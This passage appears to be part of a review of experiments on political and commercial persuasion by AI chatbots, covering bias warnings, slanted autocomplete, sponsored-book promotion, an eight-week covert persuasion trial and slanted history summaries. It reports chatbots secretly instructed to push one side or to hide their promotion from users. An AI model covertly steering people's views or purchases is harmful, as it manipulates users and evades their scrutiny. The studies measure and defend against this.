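After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model had been biased. Among those who used a partisan chatbot, 54 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". The other two options were "likely no" and "definitely no", so random answers would have produced 50 percent. Some people will also call a neutral chatbot biased. The share who spotted the slant was therefore probably well below 54 percent.

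Participants who said the chatbot was biased moved towards its position about as much as those who said it wasn't. The researchers found no significant effect of noticing in either task, though they warn that the sample may have been too small to detect one.

This result is only a correlation, because the experiment randomly assigned the chatbot but not whether people noticed its slant. A heavily slanted conversation is easier to recognise and may also be more persuasive. In an invented example, 100 people have a strongly slanted conversation and 100 have a mildly slanted one. The strong slant would move people who don't notice it by 12 points and the mild slant would move them by 3, and noticing halves the effect in both groups.

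| | Strong slant | Mild slant | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 80 people, 6 points each | 20 people, 1.5 points each | 5.1 points |
| Did not notice | 20 people, 12 points each | 80 people, 3 points each | 4.8 points |

The people who noticed the slant moved slightly more on average than those who didn't, even though noticing protected every one of them. Noticing could also look protective when it had no effect, because someone who already rejects the chatbot's view may call it biased for that reason.

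Fisher and colleagues also asked participants whether they knew more about AI than the general population, and about 40 percent said they did. Democrats who said so moved less towards the conservative side on the conservative topics than other Democrats. The budget task showed two weaker signs of a difference, for Democrats on veterans' services and for Republicans on public safety.

The study didn't assign AI knowledge at random either, so people who claim to have it may differ in other ways, such as how confident they are in their own opinions. The paper also describes adding AI knowledge to the analysis as a control variable, which shows whether knowledgeable Democrats moved differently overall, whichever chatbot they had. Testing whether knowledge weakens the effect of slant would require comparing the size of that effect between people who claim to know about AI and people who don't.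 Fisher and colleagues recommend educating users about AI, but their data are only weak evidence that this would help.

### Warnings before the conversation

An experiment can avoid these problems by deciding at random who expects the chatbot to be biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* did this in its experiment on economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. In December 2025 and January 2026, ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, tried to talk each of the 2,144 participants out of one such misconception over three exchanges. It was told to be as persuasive as possible without making up evidence.

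Before the conversation, participants saw one of four things:

- no message
- a notice that AI systems may show bias despite their developers' efforts
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side, which could bias its answers
- the same warning with a photograph and details linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the other party

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 points after the stronger warning about Altman. The stronger warning thus reduced persuasion by 28 percent (uncertainty range 16 to 40 percent). The share of people who gave up their belief completely fell from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

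The general notice made no measurable difference. People became more resistant only when they read that the chatbot favoured their opponents. The effect did not depend noticeably on how strongly they identified with their party or how much they had trusted AI beforehand.

The transcripts suggest that the warning worked by prompting participants to engage more with the chatbot. Those who had read the stronger version wrote more and argued back more, according to a language model that compared pairs of conversations. There was little sign that they had stopped paying attention or simply dismissed the chatbot.

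This result is compatible with Fisher and colleagues' finding. Their participants reported bias only after they had read the arguments and submitted their final answers, whereas someone warned beforehand can question each argument as it appears. Warned participants were also told that the chatbot was an opponent, while a participant who called Fisher and colleagues' chatbot biased may have thought it leaned their own way. The topics also differed, and it is easier to argue back about tax cuts than about covenant marriage, which many people will never have considered.

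A warning can work whether or not it is true. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave Democrats and Republicans opposite descriptions of the same model, and the warnings' effects did not differ significantly between the two groups. Both versions were accurate about Altman, who has given money to many Democrats and to Trump's inauguration fund. But the chatbot argued for the economists' view, so the warning mainly helped people keep a mistaken belief. A party that dislikes a chatbot's accurate description of its programme could use the same method by telling supporters that the chatbot is against them.

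Another experiment suggests that a warning can protect people without mentioning a party. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had chatbots argue against the views of 3,208 Americans on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some participants first read that language models can make honest mistakes, and that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate by emphasising one side. Warnings reduced the shift in opinion by an average of 48 percent. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no significant protection.

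The 48 percent may be too high as a general estimate. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the effect in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.06 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift without a warning was 8.42 points, so the reduction would be about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently.

This general warning probably worked better than DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice because it mentioned intent. Readers may be more careful with a chatbot that could be trying to manipulate them than with one that merely has flaws. But the studies also used different topics and some different models, so the wording may not fully explain the difference. Orchinik and Rand's warnings did not significantly reduce participants' trust in AI, but the researchers did not test whether the warnings would also make people resist accurate corrections.

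Warnings have failed when the bias came from an AI writing assistant rather than a chatbot. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote short essays, some with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, writes that in the first experiment, people who saw these suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the favoured side on a five-point scale than the control group, including people who accepted none of them.

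Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.

One possible reason is that a person writing an essay has no opponent to argue with. A slanted suggestion can become part of the writer's own reasoning, and the writer may then adjust their opinion to fit what they have written. Williams-Ceci and colleagues could not determine which mental process was responsible. They suspect that a warning might work only if it appears beside each suggestion.

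Telling people only that a text comes from an AI doesn't seem to help either. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, described in *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026), such a label did not make policy messages less persuasive, although most participants believed the label. It gave them no reason to think the message was one-sided.

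### Hidden promotion in a bookshop

Advertising is a useful comparison because researchers can choose which products a chatbot promotes and then ask people to identify them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a free e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

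| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| First in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

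The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or 0 if they noticed no promotion. Most people scored 0, since only 22.3 percent of those with the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6 percent of those with the concealed version reported any promotion or bias. People who noticed something usually identified the right books.

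Concealment made the chatbot's persuasion harder to detect but also less effective. Even so, people who used the concealed version chose a sponsored book nearly twice as often as people who used the search page. The warning and labels doubled the detection score but reduced how often people chose sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Learning afterwards which books were sponsored also had a limited effect. Before the researchers revealed this, 30 to 39 percent of participants preferred to keep their book rather than exchange it for a dollar. Afterwards, this share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

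Political slant differs from the promotion of sponsored books. A reader who wants a thriller may be happy with any of a dozen, so a recommendation has little existing preference to overcome. Most readers also don't see a publisher as an opponent, so a "Sponsored" label gives them much less reason to argue back than a warning about a rival party would. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so participants couldn't guess which ones the chatbot would favour, whereas someone who follows politics may recognise the other side's arguments.

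The detection rates are not directly comparable with Fisher and colleagues' 54 percent because the questions were different. But the low rates suggest that people often miss promotion on subjects where they have no firm preference, which for many voters would include a small party's transport plan.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

All of these experiments gave people a task and a reason to complete it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested hidden persuasion in a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They also built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, with web search, voice input and an app. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5.

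Participants first used the assistant for about four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. One group, of 1,422, got an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. All participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

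Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it, and because it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or AI. The secret instruction allowed the model to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted. A second model checked the mentions and removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

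As a result, the assistant rarely showed much slant, raising basic income in only about 3.4 percent of this group's conversations. After five weeks, a third of the group had seen at least one mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and that share rose to 60 percent by the end. Some of the mentions were also weak, because the model often began by acknowledging the benefits of basic income when it had to argue against it.

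The table compares the secret instruction with the single open conversation. Positive numbers in the first three rows mean movement towards the side the chatbot argued for. The third row treats support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum.

| Effect | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
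| Votes for the chatbot's side | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Impression that it was biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Impression that it was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant by the usual standard only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for movement in one direction. The effect on votes was not significant. Seven weekly surveys also showed no clear effect and no sign of one building over time.

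In a separate test with 1,000 people, the two models shifted views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation when participants had to discuss it. An inability to persuade therefore can't explain the difference.

Part of the explanation is that the arguments never reached many of the participants. The secret instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued for its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its average effect on them was:

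0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is twice the original figure but still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also much shorter. The sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation and 212 per open one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade mainly by making many claims, and one or two sentences can hold only a few.

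Time probably matters too. Participants gave their opinion immediately after the open conversation, but the last covert argument could have been weeks earlier. The covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had given the assistant an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had done so in the last seven days. This is consistent with an effect that fades, though these people may differ from the rest in other ways. Some of the tenfold difference may have disappeared within weeks, but the researchers cancelled a later survey that would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted.

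Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's views did not clearly shift more.

Few people seem to have noticed the covert persuasion. On average, those exposed to it rated the assistant only 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than those who saw neither kind of persuasion. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary users might notice even less.

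Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion could drive away a company's customers, because participants exposed to it were slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. But these participants trusted the assistant as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. Payment may have kept them using it, so the experiment can't show whether dissatisfied customers would leave.

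The open conversation is further evidence that noticing is weak protection. Its participants were far more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, yet its longer argument moved their views about ten times as much. They might have moved even further if they had noticed nothing, but the experiment did not test this.

Even if users miss a slant, outsiders can look for it by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits. An auditor of their assistant would have needed several accounts, posing as users with different opinions, because it gave some users arguments for basic income and others arguments against it.

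### When the user raises the subject

The small effect in this experiment mostly applies to a chatbot that has to wait for a chance to influence the user. A voter who asks what a party plans for pensions gives the chatbot that chance immediately. Such questions are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. But an operator who wanted to influence voters would need to slant only those conversations.

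An earlier test on the same platform is closer to this situation. In July 2026, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had secretly instructed either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version was told to search for supportive sources and to leave out harms unless the user mentioned them. It moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced version, five times the covert effect on basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

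The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and views about social media may be easier to change than views about basic income. Still, the result suggests that a hidden slant can have a moderate effect on people's views for a few weeks when they ask about the subject themselves.

A slant can also affect people who only want facts. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two historical events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies. For each event, participants read either text from Wikipedia or one of three GPT-4o summaries, written with no political instruction, a liberal framing or a conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate.

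Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

All three differences from Wikipedia are statistically significant but small, at 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. The default version's effect was too small to detect in any of the three groups separately.

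Shu and colleagues attribute the default summaries' effect to a slant the model acquired in training. They found a similar liberal framing when GPT-4o summarised other events of this kind, even with simpler instructions. But they compared the summaries with Wikipedia, which is not perfectly neutral either, so the experiment shows that the default summaries left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, not how far either text was from neutral.

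This seems to contradict Aldahoul and colleagues, who found that unsteered models had no detectable effect on voters' attitudes. However, their experiment covered current policy issues, on which more people already have an opinion. It also could not rule out small effects, possibly including a shift of 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, calls the effects modest but says they could build up with frequent use. Nobody has shown such a build-up for history summaries. The eight-week experiment found none, although its participants saw very few slanted messages.

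Karell's team deliberately chose little-known events. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell explains that a summary of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because most people already have strong views about them. This fits the larger effect that Lin and colleagues found for the ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. When a proposal is unfamiliar, voters also have less knowledge to help them notice what the chatbot has left out.
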